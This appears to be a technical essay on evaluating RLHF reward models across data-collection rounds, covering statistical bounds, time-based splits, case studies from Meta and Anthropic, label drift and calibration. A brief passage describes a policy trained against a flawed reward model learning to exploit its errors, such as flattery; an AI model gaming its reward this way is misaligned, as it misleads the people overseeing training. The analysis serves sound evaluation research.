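*Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online Temperature Sampling* (2026) uses the same form of the inequality to study generated text. Setting the right-hand side to δ, solving for ε and dividing by n shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed accuracy is within

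sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the average of the p_i. For n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 1.9 points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval at 67% accuracy would be narrower, at 1.3 points either way, but it assumes that the comparisons are independent. The argument works even when predictions change what happens next, as a reward model's scores do, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) applies it to that case.

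When several comparisons come from one conversation, p_i after the first turn is the chance of a right answer given the labels on earlier turns, not the accuracy on a fresh conversation. A developer can average the results within each conversation and count conversations instead of comparisons. This widens the bound to 3.8 points if 5,000 comparisons come from 1,250 conversations.

Checking the result repeatedly also weakens the guarantee, because each check is another chance for an unusual result. *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025) quotes a version of the inequality that holds at every point in the sequence at once, so a developer could check after every label. Its one-sided margin is wide, at 8.6 points for 5,000 comparisons. If the developer plans only ten checks, dividing δ by ten gives a margin of 2.4 points for the same number of comparisons.

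A prequential test can also reveal overconfidence. The difference between a reward model's scores for two responses implies a probability that the higher-scored one wins. Dawid and Vovk show that correct probabilities must match the outcomes on average over a long sequence, whatever process generates the data. This also holds within any subset the developer chooses before seeing the labels. If a reward model's probabilities imply it should get 72% of comparisons from a new policy version right, and it gets 60%, it is overconfident on that version.

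None of this guarantees accuracy on the next round. In the example, 60,000 comparisons place the average of the p_i within 0.6 points of 62.7%, yet accuracy in round 3 was only 60%, and round 4 could be lower. Extending such a guarantee to future data takes further assumptions. *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (2011) provides one for algorithms that change their predictions only gradually, on sequences in which distant observations become almost independent. If policies keep changing in response to the reward model, the data may not meet this independence condition.

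### How many test comparisons a round needs

For n unrelated comparisons and a true accuracy p, the standard error is sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). At 67% accuracy, 1,000 comparisons give 1.5 points.

Clustering makes this worse. If each conversation supplies m comparisons, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model being right on one and being right on another, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The last column of this table assumes four comparisons per conversation and an illustrative correlation of 0.2.

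| Test comparisons | Standard error if unrelated | Standard error with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |

Comparing two rounds takes more data than measuring one, since both figures are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 3,900 unrelated comparisons in each round. Detecting a six-point drop takes about 1,000 per round. Reserving a fixed number of comparisons per round therefore makes more sense than reserving a fixed percentage, which would leave too few from small rounds to be useful.

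Testing two reward models on the same slice measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than testing them on separate slices of the same size. The precision depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 15% of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, compared with 2.1 points for separate slices of 1,000 each.

Next-round accuracy can be measured on the whole new round, not just the permanent slice, because the reward model hasn't trained on any of that round. Testing on all 20,000 comparisons in round 3 gives a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, before accounting for clustering. The permanent slice is still needed to compare later reward models on that round.

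### Evidence from other kinds of machine learning

Several other fields have compared random splits with time splits, but the evidence is indirect because their models and data differ from those used in reward modeling. *TabReD* made three time-based splits and three random splits with the same proportions of training and test data. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, led the neural networks by less on later data than on random test sets. The paper suggests that tree-based methods may exploit leakage across time. Scores on later data also varied more between training runs, so a single run per model ranks models less reliably on a time split.

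On the five *Wild-Time* tasks scored by accuracy, Yao and colleagues found that models were 4 to 18 points less accurate on later data than on held-out data from the training period. Accuracy at classifying news headlines by topic fell from 79.4% to 70.4%. The decline wasn't always steady. Models trained on older yearbook photos did better on photos from 1991–1996 than on photos from 1981–1986. None of the 13 training methods tested, some designed for changing data, was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

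Drug discovery is a closer parallel, because chemists use earlier results to decide which compounds to make next. In *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*, Almendra and Falcao (2026) predicted whether compounds would act strongly on 14 proteins. They scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The average score was 0.72 on a random split, 0.48 after they removed test compounds that closely resembled training ones, and 0.19 on compounds published later. Removing similar compounds accounted for less than half of the difference between the random and time splits. All four types of model did much worse on later compounds, so changing the model did not solve the problem.

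There is also some evidence from drug discovery about real use. *Retrospective assessment of rat liver microsomal stability at NCATS* cites research on large Merck datasets in which time splits predicted later performance better than random splits did. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* describes the Kubinyi paradox, an early observation that the models with the best cross-validation results did worst on new compounds. But a harder test isn't necessarily more realistic. Almendra and Falcao report a warning from the chemist Robert Sheridan that predicting held-out classes of chemical structures can be harder than handling the changes in a typical project. A policy-version split could also exaggerate the difficulty if the held-out policy is very different from all the others.

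### Where these tests go wrong

The most basic problem is having too few rounds. Three rounds give two next-round accuracies, however many comparisons each round contains. If those accuracies are 64% and 60%, a confidence interval based on tens of thousands of comparisons reflects the uncertainty within those rounds but not the variation between policy updates. With only two results, reporting both is more honest than fitting a trend.

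Another mistake is to tune the reward model on the newest round and then report its accuracy on that same round. *Clever Methods of Overfitting* lists choosing settings by test performance among the ways researchers mislead themselves, and recommends keeping untouched examples for the final test. If a developer tries 20 equally good settings whose errors are unrelated, the best score on 1,000 comparisons will exceed the true accuracy by about 2.8 percentage points on average. Similar reward models share many errors, so the real excess is usually smaller.

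With three rounds, a better procedure is to train on round 1, choose the settings on round 2, retrain on both rounds and test once on round 3. Splitting round 3 into a tuning half and a test half would prevent settings from scoring well just because they happened to fit the comparisons used to choose them, but the chosen settings might still suit round 3's policy better than the next policy.

The hardest bias to remove affects comparisons between reward models. Suppose reward models A and B are equally good overall, but A overrates lists and B overrates flattery. If the next policy trains against A, the following round will contain many pairs that A gets wrong because of lists, but few that expose B's weakness. B will then look better and replace A, and the policy trained against B will learn to flatter.

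Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar effect with 18 language models. They removed test examples that were easy for one model, then ranked all 18 on the rest. Models dropped several places when they were used as the filter, except for the weakest, which had little room to fall. On test questions that people had written to fool the model RoBERTa-Large, most other models scored about the same as guessing, while RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse. The parallel is imperfect because these tests were built to target a model's errors, whereas a policy is trained to get high scores and exploits errors only where they raise its score.

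This bias also affects the accuracy matrix. In the running example, the developer trained the round 3 policy against the rounds 1–2 model. That model's 60% accuracy on round 3 may therefore be too low relative to the round 1 model's 58%, so the two-point difference may understate what the round 2 data contributed.

For a fair comparison, the developer can train one policy against reward model A and another against reward model B from the same starting point, collect comparisons from both policies, and then compare A's accuracy on the policy trained against A with B's accuracy on the policy trained against B. This doubles the training and labelling. Testing both reward models on a policy trained against neither requires less of each, but may miss errors that appear only when a policy optimises against the reward model being tested.

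## Accuracy by round at Anthropic and Meta

The most direct evidence on next-round accuracy with real human labels comes from Meta's character chatbots. Nie and colleagues published an accuracy matrix for four batches of comparisons, which resembles the invented example but has larger gaps. Anthropic's 2022 results and Meta's Llama 2 results cover only rounds that also supplied training data, but they show how much the comparisons can change during a project.

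### Four batches of character chats

The four batches date from 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024. Meta released one new version of its chat model, the policy, between consecutive batches.

Annotators compared replies in static and interactive chats. In static chats, they read an existing conversation from real users or internal testers and compared two candidates for the last reply. In interactive chats, they talked to the character themselves and compared two replies at every turn.

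At each date, the team trained a reward model on all the data so far, starting from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and tested it on all four batches. These are the results on static chats, with next-round accuracies in bold:

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | **57.2%** | 55.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
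| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | **55.7%** | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | **61.9%** | 72.0% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

The first three reward models scored about 72% on the newest batch in their training data and between 55.7% and 61.9% on the batch after it. The drops were 15, 16 and 11 points.

On interactive chats, the same three models scored 60.8%, 64.4% and 62.8% on their newest batch, and 50.3%, 51.0% and 54.6% on the next. Nie and colleagues do not give the number of test comparisons, but with 1,000 per batch the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so 50.3% and 51.0% would be indistinguishable from guessing. They suggest that interactive chats change more between batches or are harder to judge. The first explanation seems plausible because the policy helps to write the whole conversation, and the second because accuracy was lower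 even on familiar batches.

The split therefore greatly affects how good the December model looks. On its newest batch, it scored 74.2% for static chats and 66.9% for interactive ones. The table doesn't include its accuracy on the following batch, but none of its three predecessors scored above 62% on the batch that followed their own.

### Possible leakage within batches

Nie and colleagues do not explain how they separated test comparisons from training comparisons in this matrix, so turns from one interactive chat could have been in both sets. For a different test, which measured how often the reward model preferred a new version of the chat model, they say they used conversations that were not used to train the chat model.

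A leak of this kind would raise the within-round accuracies but hardly affect the next-round ones, because the training data for a September reward model cannot include chats from October. The next-round figures are therefore more reliable than the within-round ones, and the gaps between them may be too large.

The team's experiment on label noise gives some reason for caution. Training on one randomly chosen label per pair raised accuracy on single-label test pairs by only 1.2 points. With a reward model that reads both replies together, the largest gain from any of their training sets was 2.4 points. In the matrix, by contrast, adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points.

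The two experiments are not equivalent, since the first may have used much less training data. Its baseline was also well above chance, so it had evidently learned something about preferences already. Each batch may also have had its own characters, topics and annotator habits, which a reward model could learn without any leak. Still, the difference is big enough that the split needs a clearer explanation before anyone relies on the within-round accuracies.

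### Why the all-data score rose

The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy on a test set covering all data up to 29 December. Accuracy rose from 65.2% to 74.6% on static chats and from 57.3% to 65.0% on interactive ones. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that their iterative method steadily improves the reward model.

But three of the test batches were collected after the September model was trained, while the December model had trained on data from every batch in the test. This score would rise with each update even if the reward models were getting no better at evaluating responses from a new policy.

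A rough calculation shows how much of the rise comes from this. If the all-data score is a weighted average of the four batch scores, the results for the first three models imply that the batches make up about 53%, 19%, 16% and 12% of the test set. Those weights predict 74.3% for the December model, close to the reported 74.6%, so the approximation seems reasonable. Between the September and December models, the weighted gains on static chats are

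0.53 × 1.7 + 0.19 × 16.3 + 0.16 × 19.6 + 0.12 × 16.7 = 9.1 points.

Only 0.9 of those points come from the September batch, which all four models had trained on. The other 8.2 come from the three batches that the September model had not trained on.

Comparing the first three models on the December batch is a fairer test of progress, because that batch was new to all of them. They scored 57.5%, 55.5% and 61.9% on static chats, and 51.3%, 52.1% and 54.6% on interactive chats. These scores suggest some improvement, mostly from the November data. But the October model, which scored two points higher than the September model on all the data, scored two points lower on the December static chats.

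### What a fresh batch of labels adds

The measured value of new labels also depends on the test. Adding the December batch raised the all-data score for static chats by only 2.6 points, but it raised accuracy on the December comparisons by 12.3 points.

Neither figure is quite what the developer needs. The reward model trained on December's labels will guide the training of the next policy, so the useful measure is how much each batch improves accuracy on the batch after it. The matrix contains two such measurements for each type of chat:

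| Batch added | Tested on | Static chats | Interactive chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | November | 55.8% to 55.7% | 50.0% to 51.0% |
| November | December | 55.5% to 61.9% | 52.1% to 54.6% |

Fresh labels made the reward models much more accurate on the responses they came from, but only part of that gain carried over to the next batch in one case, and hardly any in the other. This supports collecting labels often, so that the policy has less time to move away from the labeled responses. It is weaker evidence that one more batch will make the reward model reliable throughout the next round of policy training. The matrix also doesn't separate the benefit of newer data from that of more data, because each model trained on all of its predecessor's data plus a new batch.

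A higher next-round accuracy does not mean that the policy update went well. Accuracy was highest, at 61.9%, on the December batch. Meta completed that batch about five weeks after releasing version 12, the update that did badly with real users.

### Other changes between Meta's batches

Besides the policy updates, image features and reply style also changed between September and December. Version 9 could generate an image when a user asked for one, and version 10, released a week after the first batch, could send one unprompted. Between those two versions, the average reply shrank from 55 tokens (words or parts of words) to 45, and the share of replies with emojis rose from 10% to 20%. Such changes alter both the conversations and the replies that annotators compare.

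The labelling may also have changed. Nie and colleagues say their batches were compatible because the annotation guidelines stayed nearly constant, but they also report adjusting the guidelines for versions 13 to 15, after version 12 overused emojis. Version 13 came out on 5 January 2025, so the new guidelines could already have applied to part of the December batch. They also collected extra pairs to correct the reward model's bias towards English replies to Hindi prompts, but do not say in which batch.

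Accuracy on the older batches stayed about the same or improved as new ones arrived. This makes it unlikely that the annotators completely reversed their criteria, but a large reward model might learn slightly different criteria for different batches, especially if each has a recognisable style. A next-round accuracy of 57% therefore reflects the combined effect of a new policy and everything else that changed that month.

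### Anthropic's three tranches

Anthropic's helpfulness data has three batches of about 44,000, 52,000 and 22,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on all three. Its accuracy was 74% on test comparisons from the starting model, 70% on those with selected replies and 67% on those from the updated policies.

If the test sets are proportional to the tranches, the pooled accuracy is

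(44 × 74 + 52 × 70 + 22 × 67) / 118 = 70.9%.

This is four points higher than accuracy on the most recent policies, because they contributed less than a fifth of the data.

*CLHA* lists the sizes of the public test sets, which can be used to estimate standard errors roughly. If Anthropic used the same test comparisons in 2022, the standard errors are about 0.9, 0.9 and 1.4 points. The seven-point fall from the first tranche to the third is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The three-point fall from the second to the third is less than twice its standard error and could be noise. The true standard errors are larger because several comparisons come from each conversation.

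The 67% was measured on the newest responses, but it is a within-round accuracy, and Bai and colleagues give no next-round figure alongside it. The last tranche also mixes responses from about five weeks of policies, and the reward model may have been more accurate on some policies than on others.

Bai and colleagues ran a related test on later responses. They trained a policy against the final reward model, saved snapshots during training and had crowdworkers compare the snapshots' responses. They converted these choices into Elo scores, which are chess ratings in which the difference between two scores implies a win rate. The reward model's scores predicted considerably larger gains than the crowdworkers' choices showed.

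Much of this discrepancy came from the prompts. During training, the policy wrote a single reply to a conversation that other models had produced, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the snapshots. When the team used the reward model to score those conversations instead, its predictions came closer to the crowdworkers' judgments. This result can't go into an accuracy matrix because it is in Elo scores, but it shows that testing a new policy on old prompts can hide part of the reward model's error.

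Some leakage is possible in this data too. *Leftover Lunch* (2023), which trains language models on Anthropic's public comparisons, removed 343 test examples because of overlapping conversation histories. It is not clear whether they overlapped with training conversations or with each other. The 343 examples are 4% of the full public test data, so even if leakage led a reward model to get all of them right instead of 71%, its pooled accuracy would rise by only about 1.2 points.

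Bai and colleagues interpret the decline from 74% to 67% as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart. Scores in *Leftover Lunch* fit this explanation. A separate public reward model gave these averages to the preferred and rejected replies in each tranche:

| Source of replies | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.3 | 34.3 | 6.0 |
| Selected replies | 50.5 | 45.3 | 5.2 |
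| Updated policies | 61.6 | 59.4 | 2.2 |

The later replies score higher and closer together. But a reward model that cannot judge good replies will also give them similar scores, so the closer scores don't prove that people would find the pairs harder. The final tranche was also the smallest in the training data, and Anthropic's pool of crowdworkers changed during the project.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

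*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger collection for an earlier family of Meta's models. Annotators produced 1,418,091 comparisons of helpfulness or safety in 14 weekly batches. Meanwhile, the team trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model, so the policy did not change with every batch.

The team held out 1,000 examples from each batch and combined them into test sets for helpfulness and safety. Using a fixed number kept the early batches represented but gave them far more weight than a random split would. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. If every batch supplied 1,000 test examples in total, the first made up 7% of the test data but 0.4% of all comparisons, while the last five made up 36% of the test data and 65% of all comparisons. If the later comparisons were harder, accuracy on this test data would be higher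 than on a random sample of all comparisons, and the gap would probably be larger for the next batch.

The final helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on the combined helpfulness test set. Touvron and colleagues also plotted accuracy as they added each week's data, and concluded that it had not yet levelled off. If they tested every model on the same combined set, this curve has the same problem as the all-data score for character chats. For a reward model trained on the first five weeks, nine of the 14 test batches would come from later weeks, and part of the later improvement would come from training on those batches.

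They warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it doesn't train on responses from the latest chat model, so they collected new comparisons before each update. They cite earlier research as evidence and do not give a next-round accuracy figure of their own. The drops of 8 to 16 points in the character chats are consistent with their warning, although those drops also include the effect of any changes in prompts and labelling.

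The absolute level of accuracy depends heavily on which pairs a team keeps. The same helpfulness reward model that scored 63.2% on Meta's comparisons scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which was also available for its training. One likely reason is that Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, whereas Meta kept them and asked annotators to rate how much better the preferred response was. On Meta's helpfulness test set, accuracy fell steeply as the ratings got weaker:

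| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

The share of pairs rated "negligibly better or unsure" also rose sharply over the 14 batches, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that as the chat model improved, annotators more often had to choose between two equally good responses. If 10% of the comparisons moved from the top rating to the bottom one, and accuracy at each rating stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall by 2.6 points even if the reward model did not change.

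The annotators and their task changed at the same time. Meta added annotators over the weeks, and the existing ones became faster. It asked them to move from simple to more complex prompts, and the reward model gave lower scores to responses to the newer prompts, which suggests that the prompts had become harder. The average comparison grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, and the average response from 159 to 259. A reward model trained on the early batches and tested on the later ones would therefore have had to handle longer texts, harder prompts, new annotators and more near-ties, as well as a different policy.

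## Telling harder comparisons from an outdated reward model

When a reward model's accuracy drops on a new round, the model may be out of date, or the new comparisons may be harder for anyone to judge. Training on fresh labels can update the model, but choosing between two equally good responses will still be hard.

In the running example, the reward model trained on rounds 1–2 scored 71% on round 2 and 60% on round 3. After the developer added round 3 to the training data, accuracy on round 3 rose to 66%. This splits the 11-point drop into two parts:

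71 − 60 = (66 − 60) + (71 − 66) = 6 + 5.

Fresh data recovered six of the eleven points. Those six include anything the model can learn from new labels, such as a new response style, topic or labelling rule. The other five could come from closer pairs, noisier labels or too few comparisons from round 3.

### Retraining on equal amounts of data

The model that scored 66% had trained on 100,000 comparisons and the one that scored 60% on 80,000, so some of the six-point gain may come from the extra data. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. In the example, going from 40,000 to 80,000 comparisons added two points on round 3. Going from 80,000 to 100,000 is about a third of a doubling, so it might add about 0.6 points. If round 3 had contained 80,000 comparisons, the training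 data would have doubled, and size alone might have explained two points.

To rule this out, the developer can replace some older comparisons with new ones instead of adding to the total. The developer trains one reward model on 80,000 comparisons from rounds 1–2, and another on 60,000 from those rounds plus the 20,000 from round 3. Repeating this with different random selections shows how much the result varies by chance.

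The remaining five points need a similar check. Round 2 supplied twice as many comparisons as round 3, so the reward model could learn more about round 2's responses. The developer can retrain with only 20,000 comparisons from round 2. If accuracy on round 2 then falls from 71% to 70%, one of the five points reflects the smaller supply of fresh data rather than harder comparisons.

### Comparing pairs with equally strong preferences

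If labellers rate how strongly they prefer a response, the developer can measure accuracy separately for each rating. Here are invented figures that fit the running example:

| Preference | Share of round 2 | Share of round 3 | Rounds 1–2 model on round 2 | Rounds 1–2 model on round 3 | Rounds 1–3 model on round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 30% | 20% | 86% | 72% | 84% |
| Moderate | 40% | 40% | 71% | 62% | 69% |
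| Slight | 30% | 40% | 56% | 52% | 54% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 71% | 60% | 66% |

With round 2's accuracies and round 3's mix of preferences, overall accuracy would be

0.2 × 86 + 0.4 × 71 + 0.4 × 56 = 68%.

The weaker preferences in round 3 therefore explain three of the five remaining points. The other two come from lower accuracy on preferences of the same strength.

The old model's 14-point fall on clear preferences is the best evidence that it is out of date, because people find those pairs easy. On slight preferences it was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. Llama 2 shows a similar pattern in a reward model trained on unsuitable data. Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then tested each on both kinds of comparison:

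| Reward model and test data | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model on helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Safety model on safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness model on safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |

On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model was 16 points less accurate than the helpfulness model where the preference was strongest, but only 2.5 points less accurate on near-ties. Only about a tenth of the safety model's training data was helpfulness data. This is only an analogy for a reward model that has fallen behind its policy, because the two models had different objectives, but it suggests checking accuracy on the clearest preferences first. Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on these pairs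 the most important for improving the chat model.

Labellers' standards for rating preference strength can drift. When near-ties become more common, as they did for Llama 2, labellers may start calling a modest difference "significantly better" because they rarely see a larger one. The developer can check for this by asking labellers to rate a shuffled sample of old and new pairs in one sitting.

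### When both responses score highly

Teams that don't collect ratings sometimes group comparisons by the reward model's own scores. Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised it. They give three explanations:

- Telling good responses apart may take more ability than telling good from bad.
- The training data contains few very good responses to learn from.
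- Two responses that both score highly have similar scores, so the pair is closer than a random one.

The developer can test each explanation. If the reward model lacks ability, a larger one trained on the same data should do better on high-scoring pairs. If it has seen too few high-scoring pairs, training on more of them should help, even if the total number of training pairs stays the same. To test whether closeness explains the difference in accuracy, the developer can check whether accuracy still differs between high-scoring and low-scoring pairs when the gap in score within each pair is the same.

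Selection is another possible cause. A response can pass the threshold because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so raising the threshold may also increase the share of overrated responses. Choosing the pairs with a separately trained reward model would reduce this effect, though two models trained on similar data may overrate the same responses.

A given score can also mean different things on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The relation between a response's score and its rank among the 100 varied by prompt. A fixed threshold might therefore select the best responses to one prompt and average responses to another.

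### Measuring agreement between labellers

Preference strength doesn't separate difficulty from label noise, because close pairs tend to be harder and to have noisier labels. For Llama 2, labellers also agreed more often when the responses were more distinct. The developer can measure noise directly by having two people independently label a random sample of pairs from each round.

If the same people label pairs from both rounds now, their agreement rates show which round's pairs are more ambiguous. Finding out whether the original labellers were careless requires duplicate labels collected during the round itself.

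Suppose agreement is 74% in round 2 and 70% in round 3, and the reward model picks the response most people prefer as often as before. How much its accuracy falls depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs:

- If every pair in a round is equally contentious, the advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to sqrt(2A − 1), where A is the agreement rate. Accuracy falls from 71% to 69.2%.
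- If labellers all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the advantage shrinks in proportion to 2A − 1. Accuracy falls to 67.5%.

Noise would then explain between 1.8 and 3.5 of the five remaining points. Weak preferences are one cause of disagreement, so these points overlap with the three that came from weaker preferences, and the two figures shouldn't be added.

Small samples make such differences hard to detect. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers on about 320 pairs, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. With 2,000 pairs from each round, the difference between two rounds' agreement rates has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

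Agreement between labellers can stay high when their judgements shift, if they all shift the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could cause this. They add the labeller's state, s, to the Bradley–Terry model, so the score of response y to prompt x becomes r(x, y | s). The reward model then learns from preferences averaged over the states present in the data. If the effects of state are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act like random noise and average out as labels accumulate. But if a whole team is under strain for weeks, the effect can remain after averaging.

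This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence about strain comes from content moderation, not from ranking responses, and that preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what labellers saw earlier. A developer who wants to test for strain needs to log these from the start.

### Relabelling old pairs

The direct test for preference drift is to show old pairs to current labellers, under current instructions. Some answers will change by chance even if preferences haven't, so the developer needs a baseline for how often this happens. For example, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that one annotator had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions.

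A better test compares three agreement rates on the same pairs: between two old labels, between two new labels, and between an old label and a new one. Let p be the chance that a labeller in the old round prefers the first response in a pair, and q the chance that a current labeller does. If the labels are independent, the expected rates for that pair are

- old with old: p² + (1 − p)²
- new with new: q² + (1 − q)²
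- old with new: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If p and q are the chances that an old and a new label favor a given response, the average of the old–old and new–new agreement rates, minus the old–new rate, equals (p − q)². For example, if old labels agree with each other 74% of the time, new labels do the same, and old labels agree with new ones 70% of the time, the average squared change is 0.04, or a typical shift of about 20 percentage points in the chance of preferring a given response. Random noise alone would make all three rates equal.

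The developer can't go back and collect a second label from the time of an earlier round, which is a good reason to label part of every round twice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch annotator drift. Repeating a small set of pairs in every round could serve both purposes, as long as labellers don't recognise them.

If the test finds drift, the developer can look for its cause by having current labellers judge the old pairs under both the old and the new instructions. Differences between the two sets of answers are due to the instructions. If the answers under the old instructions differ from the old labels, that difference probably comes from a change in the labellers.

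Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a more detailed version of this test on a different kind of judgement. They asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. To stop people recognising these, the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on pairs that involved more trade-offs. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would therefore get the same share of these comparisons wrong.

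To look for changes in how people decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak, at −0.12. There was clearer evidence of change in the least stable group, which had 153 people. When the researchers trained a model on one session from a person in this group and tested it on that person's later sessions, its error rate rose with time since training in three of four tests. Random noise would have kept the error rate roughly constant. Preference data could drift more, or differently, in a project that lasts months and changes its staff.

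### Changing the responses while keeping the prompts

To separate the effects of new prompts and new responses, a developer who has kept the old policy can have both policies answer both sets of prompts. The same labellers then judge all four sets of pairs. Here are invented results for the rounds 1–2 model:

| | Old policy's responses | New policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 71% | 64% |
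| New prompts | 69% | 60% |

Switching from the old responses to the new ones causes a drop of seven points on the old prompts and nine on the new prompts. Switching from the old prompts to the new ones causes a drop of two points with the old policy and four with the new policy. Most of the total drop therefore comes from the responses. Some of the new responses may be harder to judge, so the developer still needs to measure agreement and preference strength in each of the four sets.

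This test is less realistic for long conversations, because an old prompt may contain several replies from the old policy, and the conversation would have gone differently with the new one. Bai and colleagues' comparison of whole conversations with single replies, described earlier, showed how much this can matter.

### Checking log loss and calibration

Unlike accuracy, the average training loss, also called log loss, penalises confident mistakes more than narrow ones. If two reward models both get 60% of comparisons right, but one always gives its favoured response a 60% chance of winning and the other always gives 80%, their log losses are 0.673 and 0.778. Giving both responses an even chance every time would result in a log loss of 0.693, which is better than the second model's.

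A reward model is calibrated if responses it gives an 80% chance of winning win about 80% of the time. If the responses in each pair become closer in quality and the model stays calibrated, its score differences shrink and its predicted accuracy falls along with its actual accuracy. An outdated model may instead keep making confident predictions based on features that no longer separate good responses from bad ones.

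Overconfidence has other explanations too. If labellers become careless, accuracy falls while the scores stay the same, and a good reward model looks overconfident. An outdated model can also be well calibrated if it gives unfamiliar responses similar scores because it can't tell them apart. Evaluators should therefore interpret calibration alongside the retraining and agreement tests.

Calibration also needs a baseline, because some reward models are miscalibrated before the data changes. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated on similar data, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measured accuracy and calibration while shifting prompts and responses separately. Before any shift, its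 reward model was 72.3% accurate, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 14.53 points on average. A similar gap for that model in a new round would not be evidence that anything had changed.

### Why unlimited old data may not be enough

The misspecification argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentioned earlier, is easiest to see in an example.

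Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only learn that longer is always better or always worse. The old policy writes answers of 100 to 300 words, so the model learns that longer is better. If the new policy writes answers of 300 to 500 words, the model ranks every pair incorrectly. More comparisons from the old policy would only reinforce the mistake, even though every label is correct.

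The general argument runs as follows. Let L_new(θ) be the expected loss on the new policy's comparisons of a reward model with parameters θ. Let θ_old be the parameters that fit the old policy's comparisons best, and θ_new those that fit the new policy's best. With unlimited old data, training leads to θ_old. But θ_new has the lowest possible loss on the new policy, so

L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new).

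More old data can't close this gap. The gap disappears if the reward model can represent human judgement exactly, because the same parameters are then best for both policies. The inequality applies to loss, so accuracy may fall by more or less than one would expect from the loss, or not at all.

The paper illustrates the problem with a small neural network that learns a bumpy reward function over two dimensions. The network was accurate where the first policy drew its samples, but became less accurate as the policy moved away. The policy's true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining the network on the same samples, with more weight on those typical of the new policy, restored its accuracy for that policy.

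Large reward models are much more flexible than that network, so they may be less misspecified. To see whether more old data would help, a developer can train on increasing amounts of it and plot accuracy on the new round. If the curve levels off below the accuracy reached with fresh data, the cause may be misspecification or a lack of relevant examples, because responses typical of the new policy can be so improbable under the old one that even a huge sample contains none. In either case, collecting more comparisons from the old policy would be a poor use of money.

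### When no set of scores fits

The argument so far concerns a reward model that can't learn the right scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves a related result for preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. One of its examples has three people who rank responses A, B and C as follows:

- person 1: C, A, B
- person 2: B, C, A
- person 3: A, B, C.

Three people can each rank A, B and C consistently even though two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model can't represent this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

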